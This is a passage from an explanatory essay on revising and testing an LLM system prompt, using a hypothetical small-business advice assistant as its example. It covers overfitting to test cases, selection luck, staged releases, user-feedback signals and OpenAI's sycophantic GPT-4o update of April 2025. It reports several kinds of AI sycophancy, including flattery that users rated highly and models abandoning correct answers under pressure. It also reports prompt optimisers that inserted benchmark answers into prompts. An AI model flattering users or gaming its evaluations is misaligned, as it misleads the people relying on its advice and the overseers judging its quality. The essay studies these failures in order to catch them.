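The results of an ablation apply only to the model it was run on. Anthropic wrote its length limit for the wordy Opus 4.7, but users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got it too. Two lines that conflict on one model may also work together without trouble on another. When Anand and Chattaraj compared how their instruction pairs interacted across three models, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.28.

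An old prompt can make a new model look incompetent. Gwern's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a user who complained that Claude models couldn't do the simplest copyediting. The cause was a system prompt left over from ChatGPT.

More often, an old line becomes unnecessary or too rigid. Claude Code's prompt used to include an instruction to write no code comments by default, because older models wrote many incorrect ones. For newer models, Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The 80% cut to that prompt applies only to the newest models, and older ones still get the full text. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports a similar cut to the prompt of a code-review agent running on Claude Opus 5, with no change in quality and less than half the cost. But the company removed four subordinate agents at the same time, so the shorter prompt can't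 account for all of the saving.

Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, recommends a more drastic routine for each new model. The developer deletes the whole prompt, does real work with the model, and restores a line only after the model has repeatedly made the mistake that the line prevented (Vonk, 2026, *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months*). This quickly removes lines that people would otherwise be afraid to delete. Vonk's own instruction files had grown to 413 lines, and he had never removed a line from the file for his website.

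A programmer can usually notice and undo a bad edit to his code, but a baker may act on bad advice by signing a lease, which is hard to undo. The bakery team should therefore try the bare prompt only on its development cases and regression suite, not on customers. Even then, it should be slow to drop lines that guard against rare disasters, because tests can easily miss such failures. If the assistant would tell one owner in a thousand to stop paying payroll taxes, the team would need about 3,000 runs on relevant requests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

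## How a prompt becomes overfitted to its test cases

A prompt is overfitted if it suits the cases its developers used to write it and does less well on new ones. Developers hesitate to delete a line from a prompt partly because it seemed necessary when somebody added it. Suppose the bakery team keeps adding lines for a year, until the prompt does well on all 100 development cases. New customers may notice no improvement.

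A prompt can become overfitted to its test cases in three ways. Rules written for single incidents accumulate and begin to conflict. Developers try many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Or the wording gradually becomes better suited to the model judge than to the users.

### Rules written for single incidents

After the baker's complaint, the developers might add "If the sales figures cover only December, ask about the other months." For the caterer, they might add "If the user wants a van on credit, ask how many bookings she has", and for the florist, "Do not mention cancellations if the user has six or more signed customers." Each line fixes the case it came from, but none applies to a hairdresser who plans a second salon after one good summer. The florist's line does apply to a gardener who has six contracts and whose largest client is about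 to leave, so the assistant would not mention cancellations to him even though he needs to hear about them.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied the same problem in prompts that a language model rewrites automatically after seeing its mistakes. One of their examples is a prompt for counting objects. An instruction to list every item before counting helps with almost any question, whereas a rule that tomatoes are vegetables helps only when tomatoes come up. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

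inefficiency = length × (1 − average scope)

where a rule's scope is, roughly, the share of inputs to which it is relevant. A prompt of 400 tokens (fragments of words) with an average scope of 0.8 scores 80, while one of 1,200 tokens with an average scope of 0.3 scores 840.

Nobody can measure scope exactly, so one method uses a model to sort proposed corrections into general rules, patches for single cases and style changes, and keeps only the general rules. After each rewrite, it also checks whether the prompt has become much longer or narrower.

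Fu and colleagues developed prompts on easy puzzles and one set of arithmetic problems, then tested them on harder puzzles and other arithmetic problems with four small models. Phi-3.5 Mini solved 46.1% of the five-object deduction puzzles with prompts from TextGrad, an established method. It solved 57.0% with a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 57.9% with TextReg's prompts. Both the puzzle difficulty and the model changed between development and testing, so we can't tell which change harmed the TextGrad prompts more. All the tasks had answer keys, unlike business advice.

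Fu and colleagues warn that an overfitted prompt may still do well on unseen cases from the same source as the development cases. The bakery team's held-out set comes from the same logs, complaints and accountants as its development set, so a prompt could do well on both and still be overfitted.

### Too many instructions

A long list of rules is hard to follow even if none of them conflict. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time, independently, it will follow all of 10 rules in 82% of its replies, all of 30 in 55% and all of 80 in 20%. In practice, adding rules also makes the model less likely to follow each one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that as the number of instructions grew, models followed a smaller share of them and satisfied the whole list less often.

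Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as word counts and required phrases. By 80 rules, the share of replies that obeyed every rule had fallen to zero for all five models, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message. Compliance can drop much earlier than that, and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop beyond 15 constraints for nearly all the models it tested. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, estimated that GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 simple word-replacement rules at once and still get them right 95% of the time.

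These limits don't translate directly into a maximum length for a system prompt, because all of Eliav's rules applied to every reply, while most of the bakery prompt's 30 lines apply only to some requests. But extra lines can still make the assistant less predictable. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, notes that outputs can be significantly less stable when guidelines are more numerous or conflict.

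A model judge may not detect that a prompt has too many instructions for the model to follow. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a model judge scored compliance at 0.657 and a programmatic check scored it at 0.213.

### The best draft is partly the luckiest

Suppose the bakery developers write ten drafts of a line to cure version B's rudeness, and run each draft once on the 50 flawed plans in the development set. Suppose also that all ten are equally good and really succeed on 70% of such cases. The standard error of each score is

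√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points

On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a normal curve is 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The winning draft will therefore score about 80%, and the developers will see a ten-point improvement that isn't real. The table shows how far, on average, the winner's score exceeds its true success rate for other numbers of drafts and cases.

| Equally good drafts | 50 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
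|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 points | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

These figures assume that the drafts' errors are independent. But drafts of one prompt resemble each other and are tested on the same cases, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, we multiply the figures by √(1 − 0.5), and the illusory ten-point gain shrinks to about seven points.

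Real drafts also differ in quality, so the highest scorer usually is a little better than the rest. According to Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the share of the winner's lead over the average draft that is real is

s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the drafts' true quality and e is the spread of the errors they don't share. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of three points and the errors are independent. With 50 cases, the best of ten drafts will appear to beat the average by 11 points but will really beat it by about two. With 200 cases, the apparent lead is seven points and the real one is three. Choosing the top scorer is therefore sensible, but the score that won it the contest is a bad estimate of how well it will do.

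Running the winning draft again on the same cases will remove the luck in its first replies, but you need new cases to tell whether the draft just happens to suit these 50 plans.

### What happens over many rounds

Developers usually run more than one round. They start each new set of drafts from the previous winner and score them on the same cases, so the prompt keeps the advantage it gained by luck and may gain more. Hu and Tang measured this with models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting messages from bank customers and solving mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of cases. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 other cases.

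When the loop reused 16 cases, the final score on those cases was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of the real improvement came from the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace.

Another of their experiments is closer to revising a mature system prompt, because Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already competent. With 16 cases, the loop reported gains of 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank messages. On new cases, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on questions and didn't change on bank messages. Each figure is an average of only four runs, but the results suggest that any team refining a good prompt against a small set of favourite examples risks seeing gains that don't carry over to new cases.

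In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) show how to judge whether a gain is larger than luck would produce. They take the difference between the winning prompt's score and the original's on each test case, then subtract the average difference, which removes the gain but keeps the variation. They randomly flip the signs of the results to simulate as many candidates as the real search tried, and keep the best. Repeating this 20,000 times shows how large a gain a search would usually report if no candidate were better than the original.

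Two searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash on mathematics problems each had a reported gain of 6.0 points. The first made 20 comparisons on 50 problems. Its median simulated gain was 6.2 points, so the reported gain was about what luck alone would produce. On new problems, the gain was 0.4 points. The second search compared three candidates on 100 problems, and only 5% of its simulated gains reached 4.9 points. On new problems, its gain was 4.4 points. The simulation ignores the fact that successive drafts resemble each other, and Giummarra and colleagues don't recommend using it as a pass mark, but it takes seconds to run and needs no new replies.

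The gap is smaller in some experiments. When GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller models, Mitra and Mahmud found an average gain of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on unseen cases.

### A research agent with the answers in its prompt

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish luck from memorised answers. Their agent ran on GPT-5.4 and had two system prompts. One gave instructions for planning a report and delegating the research, and the other for searching a fixed collection of news articles. A program called GEPA had GPT-5.5 read records of the agent's attempts, diagnose what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.

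Each report received a score between 0 and 1, and a report with a wrong answer scored zero. If the answer was correct, the score depended on whether the cited pages existed, were about the claim and supported it, and on whether the citations were numbered properly. Model judges did much of the grading, but the correctness check used reference answers, so the study had a partial answer key, which the bakery team lacks.

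The researchers put 24 tasks in the training set, 24 in the validation set (for choosing between candidates) and 500 in the test set. They assigned whole topics to one set or another, so an answer copied from a training article could not help with a test question. GEPA produced six new candidates, and the best raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test set, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107) is real, but the validation gain was more than two and a half times as large. Two further runs of the search also improved the test score, by 0.130 and 0.112.

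The winning prompts contained sections with titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which listed training questions with their answers. These sections made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the research prompt. The copied answers seemed the obvious reason for the inflated validation score, so Lumer and colleagues tested the original and winning prompts on more questions.

| Questions | Number | Gain from the winning prompts |
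|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 24 | +0.202 |
| Test tasks on new topics | 500 | +0.079 |
| The training questions themselves | 24 | +0.090 |
| New questions on training topics with copied answers | 48 | +0.071 |
| New questions on the other training topics | 48 | +0.154 |

The winning prompts improved scores hardly more on the training questions than on new topics, and the agent answered the training questions correctly equally often under both sets of prompts. The copied answers seem not to have helped. The agent already passed the correctness check on 92% of the training questions, so it had little use for an answer list. Such a list may help much more when a model can't find the answers itself. In a diagnostic run by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy on test examples was 95.3% when the optimiser had seen them and 73.4% when it hadn't.

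Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated validation score mainly to choosing a winner using 24 tasks and a noisy judge. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The gain varied between test tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The highest-scoring of six equally good, independent rewrites would therefore look about 0.08 better than it was. The actual gap was 0.123, which is larger but still within the range expected from chance.

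The search results also depended on the kind of feedback GPT-5.5 received. When it saw a separate assessment of each criterion, the resulting prompts gained 0.075 on 120 new tasks. When it saw only one overall score, they lost 0.021. The writer can't learn from a single score that the links work but the sources don't support the claims. Each result averages only two runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they give the bakery developers another reason to read every row of their rubric and not only the total.

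Finally, Lumer and colleagues deleted the copied answers and kept the general rules, such as putting the answer first, making one claim per citation and checking that the page supports it. On 100 new tasks, this shorter recipe recovered 0.047 of the full prompts' gain of 0.083, or 57%. They made the recipe by cutting down the winning prompts, so although they call it hand-written, the experiment doesn't show that a person would have thought of these rules without the search. The intervals around the recipe's gain and the full prompts' further gain both include zero, so 100 tasks were too few to say how much the copied answers contributed. The test on the training questions is stronger evidence against them.

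The general rules also made some responses worse. When the agent gave its answer first, it sometimes committed to a wrong one where the original prompt had led it to hedge. The bakery team's "say so first" instruction could easily have the same effect on an assistant that isn't sure whether a flaw is serious.

### Wording that pleases the judge

The bakery rubric awards points for naming the flaw and explaining how it could harm the business. A developer who knows this may add "Name the main risk and explain how it could harm the business" to the prompt. Nearly every reply will then contain two sentences that a judge can match to the criteria. Customers may find those sentences tiresome, particularly if the main risk is small.

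In Lumer and colleagues' study, the agent, the judges and the model that rewrote the prompts all came from OpenAI, so the rewrites could have been fitted to biases shared by that family of models. When the researchers regraded 12 test tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. This suggests that the improvement didn't depend on those biases, but 12 tasks are too few to settle the matter, and Claude may share some of the same biases.

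The bakery team can find out why a winning draft looks so good by testing it in stages. Suppose the draft's lead over version A changes like this (the figures are invented):

| Test | Lead over version A |
|---|---|
| The run that chose the draft | 18 points |
| A second run on the same cases | 15 points |
| Held-out cases, same judge | 8 points |
| Held-out cases, graded by the accountants | 3 points |

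The fall from 18 to 15 points suggests that the draft had some lucky replies. The fall from 15 to 8 suggests that it suits the development cases, either by luck or because it contains narrow rules. Checking the prompt for mentions of vans and December will help decide which. A judge that makes random errors equally often on both versions shrinks a lead, as explained earlier, so the accountants should have found a larger lead than the judge did. They found a smaller one, which suggests that the judge overrates the draft because of its wording. Each figure has a margin of error, so the team needs enough cases at every stage to read much into a difference of a few points.

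### Moving the prompt to another model

A prompt can also become fitted to the model its writers used. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts that help Qwen3.5-9B separate the overlapping conversations in a busy chat channel. In some runs they improved the instructions, and in others the layout of the messages in the prompt. They then gave the optimised prompts to Gemma 4 12B unchanged.

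The improved instructions helped Gemma in three of four set-ups, and in the fourth the search had kept the original instructions. The new layouts had helped Qwen in all four set-ups, but in most of them Gemma did worse with the new layout than with the starting prompt. The researchers ran each search only once, so the pattern may not be general. Still, it suggests that an explanation of the task carries over to another model better than a layout that happens to suit one model. When the bakery team changes models, it should therefore test its prompt's headings and line order as well as its content.

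### Evidence that prompts often generalise

Prompts are short, and developers usually write them in ordinary language, so they have much less room to fit accidents of the data than a model with billions of adjustable parameters. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee. In a standard form, for one chosen prompt, it reads

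true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) ÷ 2m]

Here m is the number of labelled cases and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. P is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, computed without using those cases. P is fairly high for a plain question but tiny for a long prompt full of odd exceptions. A tiny P makes the last term large and the guarantee weak.

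Madras and colleagues applied a related formula to one yes/no task, detecting hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the formula guaranteed an error rate below 46.8%, and the actual rate on test cases was 11.2%. A longer prompt, chosen only for its accuracy, had an actual error rate of 14.1%, but its guaranteed limit was above 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The difference between the two actual error rates could be due to chance. The theory gives a good reason to prefer short, natural wording, but a limit of 46.8% is too loose for choosing between two prompts that differ by a few points.

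In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) found no noticeable gap between the cases used to revise a prompt and new cases. Three differently worded prompts asked a model to record 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury. An automatic procedure revised one of the prompts using 150 summaries and reduced the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. The median kappa between the prompts was 0.70 on both those summaries and 150 new ones.

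That procedure involved only two revisions, and Murin consulted the new summaries once, after both revisions, so chance improvements had little opportunity to accumulate. Kappa here also measures agreement among the three prompts, which can all produce the same wrong answer.

The studies reached different results on overfitting partly because their search methods differed. Hu and Tang's loops ran for up to 20 rounds of choices, some of them on 16 cases, whereas Murin's procedure made two revisions on 150 cases. The standard a prompt had to meet also differed between the studies. A prompt with a 14% error rate on old cases and 17% on new ones generalises well for most purposes. But if the latest edit was supposed to gain three points, the same difference cancels the whole improvement.

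A new prompt can be better than the old one even when its score is inflated. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points with 16 validation cases, but the real gain was 19.2. The starting prompt was so basic that almost any sensible revision helped. The bakery team has already made most of the easy improvements to its prompt, so a larger part of any further measured gain is likely to be luck.

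### Protecting the held-out cases

The first remedy is to estimate the gain on cases that were not used to choose the draft. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 cases, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused cases removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is accurate enough to show when most of a reported gain isn't real, but the researchers estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred cases.

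Stricter rules for accepting a draft were less useful. Hu and Tang tried requiring a statistically significant win, and also tried choosing a draft on half of the cases and confirming it on the other half. Neither rule reliably produced better final prompts than keeping the top scorer, and on one task the significance test missed most of the available improvement. While they are still editing, developers can keep the highest-scoring draft without trusting its score as a measure of how well it will do on other cases.

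Held-out cases become less reliable as the team uses their scores to choose or edit drafts, even if no developer reads the cases. If the team runs ten equally good drafts on its 200 held-out cases and releases the winner, the winner's score will be about five points too high, as in the earlier table. Scores also become inflated, though more slowly, if the team tests one draft, edits it in response to the score and tests again.

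In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which Giummarra and colleagues explain keeps results valid when the same data is used repeatedly and adaptively. Developers can't see the held-out cases directly. They submit each draft to a program, which compares the draft's scores on the development and held-out sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only the development score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the held-out cases. If the scores are far apart, it reports the held-out score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. With only 200 cases, the noise needed to protect the held-out set would probably hide the differences the bakery team cares about.

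The team can set a budget for held-out tests without adding noise to the scores. It compares drafts on the development set and tests only one finalist at a time on the held-out set. After three such tests, each of them recorded, it moves the old cases to the development set and collects new ones from recent logs. Even if three finalists were equally good, the highest of their scores would be almost three points too high, so the last test before a release should use cases that no earlier draft has been tested on.

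Some of the new cases should also be unlike the old ones. For example, the team could keep every case about missing licences out of the development set. If a draft improves the advice on all the other flaws but not on licences, it probably gives the model a list of flaws to check for rather than a way to find them.

### Fewer and more general lines

The developers can replace the three lines about December, vans and signed customers with one: "Before the user commits money, check that her evidence covers enough time and enough customers to justify it." The new line also applies to the hairdresser, and it lets the assistant warn the gardener. To write a line like this, developers can ask what the baker and the caterer had in common, then try the answer on an unrelated business.

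A line in a prompt can also be too general. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a GPT-4o assistant that guided people through reflection exercises. Its prompt told it not to be overly agreeable, but it would not challenge the participants. It was better at following rules that anyone could check. Its replies averaged 3.8 sentences in a study where the prompt said to avoid long responses, and 2.3 in another where the prompt set a limit of two sentences, although the participants also differed. "Be candid" may therefore do very little, while the line about time and customers at least tells the assistant what to look for.

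Some narrow lines in a prompt are worth keeping, such as those that guard against rare disasters. Fu and colleagues also let their method keep a specialised rule when the task requires it.

The team can delete any of the other lines that showed no benefit in its ablations. The shortened prompt is a new draft, so the team should test it on cases it didn't use to choose the deletions.

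## Releasing the revision and reading user signals

The bakery team can't release the original version B because it failed the "no worse than" test on sound plans. Suppose the developers have since reworded the line, and the new wording has passed every test in the plan on fresh held-out cases. From here on, "version B" refers to the reworded prompt.

Customers will still send messages the team didn't anticipate and react to the replies in ways that stored test cases can't reproduce. The team should therefore release B in stages, so that any fault the tests missed affects only a few people at first.

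### Releasing in stages

The company's own staff use B first, in exactly the product that customers will get. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff do this. One of those faults was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. An experiment that ran only on internal systems and a change in how the product displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. If the bakery company's staff try B through an internal tool that adds its own line, they are testing a different prompt. Few staff are about to sign a lease, so their situation also differs from that of customers.

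Next, the team gives B to a random 5% of customers. A program can choose them by computing a number from each account's identifier, so that each customer keeps the same version across conversations. Suppose customers start 20,000 conversations a week, about 1,000 of them with B. (All the figures about this release are invented.) If B gives a disastrous reply once in 1,000 conversations, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once that week. A full release would produce about 20 disastrous replies a week.

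The team writes its stopping rules before the release. Some depend on a single event, such as advice to stop paying payroll taxes, and whoever is on duty then restores version A at once. Others depend on counts, and their thresholds need to allow for chance. If the 5% group normally makes two complaints a day, it will make four or more on about one day in seven by chance, so a rule that stops the release at four would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping a harmless release within a week. Seven or more complaints in a day would happen by chance less than once in 200 days. Comparing B's complaints with those from an equally large random group on A is better still, because a bad week for the whole product affects both groups. Anthropic at first found complaints about Claude Code hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback.

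Before each increase in B's share, the team waits for a fixed period, often called a soak period, because some faults take time to appear. The Claude Code bug, for example, affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Questions about payroll may cluster at the end of the month, so the bakery team should wait at least a month before giving B to everyone. During that time it can also run its automatic checks on live replies, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends, because a gap between live and test results may reveal a regression.

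The team also needs a tested way to return to version A. Restoring the old text takes a minute, but ongoing conversations will still contain B's replies, which the model will process along with the restored prompt. The team must decide whether to switch those conversations at once or let them finish with B, and should rehearse the switch with staff. It should also rerun the regression suite on A shortly before the release, because the provider may have changed the model since A's last test.

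### What a live comparison adds

Once the 5% stage has passed without trouble, the team can run an A/B test, giving each version to a random half of its customers. The test uses real messages in their real proportions, and it can measure what users do after a reply.

A live test also measures something different from the held-out test, because the replies influence what users ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's drafts are much more often excellent. On difficult requests, 70% of the new model's drafts are usable, against 30% of the old model's. Users who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, while those who get an ordinary one send another routine request. In the second round, the new model gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones,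 and the old model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. In that round, 72% of the new model's drafts are usable, against 83% of the old model's. A live test that counted usable drafts would favour the old model, although the new one is at least as good on both kinds of request.

The success rate can also rise without any reply getting better. The original version B had a success rate of 86% on real requests, against 88% for version A. If B's needless warnings had led half of the owners with plans to stop asking about them, the remaining requests would have been mostly about invoices, and its success rate would have risen to 89%. To detect this, the team should report the success rate for each kind of request and each kind's share of all requests.

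Li also shows that the held-out test and the live test will have the same winner if the new version's lead on identical messages is large enough compared with the change in what users ask. A one-line edit rarely produces a large lead, so the bakery team can't assume the two tests will agree.

Offline scores can also be poor predictors of live results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied 27 live experiments at Meta, some of them on system prompts. On seven of these, they tested five evaluators that the company already used, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks. The best had an F1 score of 47% for predicting which changes would raise or lower engagement (roughly, how much people use the assistant), and the worst scored zero. A predictor they built for this purpose scored 72%. But because the experiments measured engagement, a judge that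 rewards candour may fail to predict their results and still assess the advice correctly.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead the team |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the few users who rate a reply liked it | An owner may dislike a justified warning |
| Retention | Whether users come back | An owner who drops a bad plan may have nothing more to ask |
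| Repeated questions | Whether the first reply settled the matter | An owner may understand the warning and hope for a different answer |
| Complaints | Problems that users notice and resent | A florist can't tell that a warning was needless |
| Expert review of sampled conversations | Whether the advice was sound | The expert doesn't know what the owner did next |

Thumbs ratings are a particularly poor guide to harm that users haven't noticed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. A classifier flagged conversations in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average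 when users had adopted the model's value judgments or acted against their own values, perhaps because those transcripts often contained signs of regret. Users may mark down bad advice once they know it was bad, but the baker might not know until the second year of her lease. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Retention has a similar weakness. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Compared with people who had a neutral assistant, those with a sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to AI instead of to friends and family. This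 was linked to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, not to greater certainty. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats return visits as a sign of usefulness but adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both can be true, so retention is hard to interpret without knowing why people came back.

Expert review is the only signal in the table that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The accountants can grade 100 random conversations about plans from each group, with personal details removed and the version hidden. A model can grade more conversations if the team checks its grades against the accountants'. Anthropic did a similar automated review, using one classifier to find requests for personal guidance among roughly 639,000 conversations. Another classifier looked for sycophancy, using criteria such as whether Claude pushed back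 and whether its praise matched the merit of an idea. An average over all subjects would have hidden the worst ones. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### When candour costs approval

Suppose 60% of owners who hear a justified warning rate the conversation favourably, compared with 90% of those who hear only congratulations. Suppose also that 30% of the warned owners go ahead with their flawed plans, compared with 70% of the others. These rates are the same under both versions, and the only difference is that B warns more owners.

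| Owners with flawed plans | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the warning | 40% | 80% |
| Rate the conversation favourably | 78% | 66% |
| Go ahead with the plan | 54% | 38% |

B lowers approval by 12 points and prevents 16 bad decisions per 100 owners. The team would see only the drop in approval, because it can't observe who signs a lease. The team needs about 216 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Collecting them would take more than four weeks with half the customers on each version and one owner in 20 leaving a rating.

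In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar conflict between accuracy and approval. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with a prompt asking for accuracy and independent judgment, and with two prompts asking for mild or strong flattery. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model ended up with the right one on 81.9% of questions under the accuracy prompt and 59.6% without special instructions. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, participants gave the model with the accuracy prompt an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the model without special instructions.

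The accuracy and the ratings came from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. It also can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, and the accuracy prompt scored low on respect as well. Conversations had nearly the same number of exchanges in all four set-ups, so a team that tracked only conversation length would probably have noticed no difference.

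The bakery team can separate the two explanations by reading conversations that got a thumbs-down. If B's warning was justified and polite, the lost approval is a consequence of candour. If the reply was rude or warned somebody with a sound plan, the thumbs-down points to a real fault. The team can also ask owners three months later whether the advice helped. OpenAI planned a similar shift towards long-term satisfaction after its trouble with GPT-4o. But an owner who drops a plan never finds out whether it would have failed, so even a late rating may underrate B.

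### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of good scores conflicting with experts' unease is the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

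The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them felt this one was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the launch evaluations tested for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model because users had responded well.

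The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the quickest part of the product to change. Willison published both versions of the prompt. The edit replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The company believes the edit reduced much of the harm, but it has given no figures. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

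OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to evaluate sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing, and said it might add an early phase for volunteers. It now plans to announce even subtle updates. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

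This was mainly an update to the model, but a team revising a prompt relies on the same kinds of evidence and can misread it the same way. A prompt can also cause sycophancy without any change to the model. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the prompt with instructions for strong flattery cut accuracy under pressure to 8.7%.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tried them on users. Users responded best to the one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.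 OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the reporting suggests that the warning was more specific than "slightly off".

OpenAI returned to a March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

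### A veto for experts or a test for flattery

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its evaluations and A/B tests over its experts' vibe checks. On this view, experts should be able to block a launch. OpenAI's experts noticed a fault that none of the scores had captured, and people who know a product well will probably notice such faults again.

People remember this objection because it was right, but nobody has published how often such objections are wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, describes how hard it can be to pin down what is odd about a model, and how easily testers can talk themselves into either opinion. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate prompts have a serious hidden fault, and that experts object to 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the others. They will object to 24 candidates, of which only 6 are faulty. An objection therefore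 raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 25%, which justifies an investigation but not an automatic veto.

The other view is that OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's main conclusion was that it urgently needed one, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A team can run a test on every candidate, and the result doesn't depend on who takes part in the release decision. But sjadler (2025), who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such a test would have shown.

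The answer might have depended on the test. Naveed and Fain found that when users said they liked a piece of work, the model gave more positive feedback in 95% of comparisons that weren't ties without special instructions, and in 90% under a prompt for strong flattery. On that test, the ordinary model looks as sycophantic as the one told to flatter, but the test of accuracy under pressure puts them 51 points apart. OpenAI would also have needed a pass mark, because HH might have looked just a little worse if compared only with GG, which was already sycophantic.

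A sycophancy test would still have been useful, because it could have turned a vague worry into a number that the decision-makers had to explain. But it would catch only sycophancy, and the next fault may be something else. Experts can help notice which test is missing, and the team then has to build it before expanding the release.

### When the signals disagree

The bakery team should decide in advance how to handle conflicts, and name one person to apply the rule. Under the following rule, user approval never overrides a confirmed fault, and the team returns everyone to version A after a single serious harm.

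| Judge scores | User signals | Expert impressions | Action |
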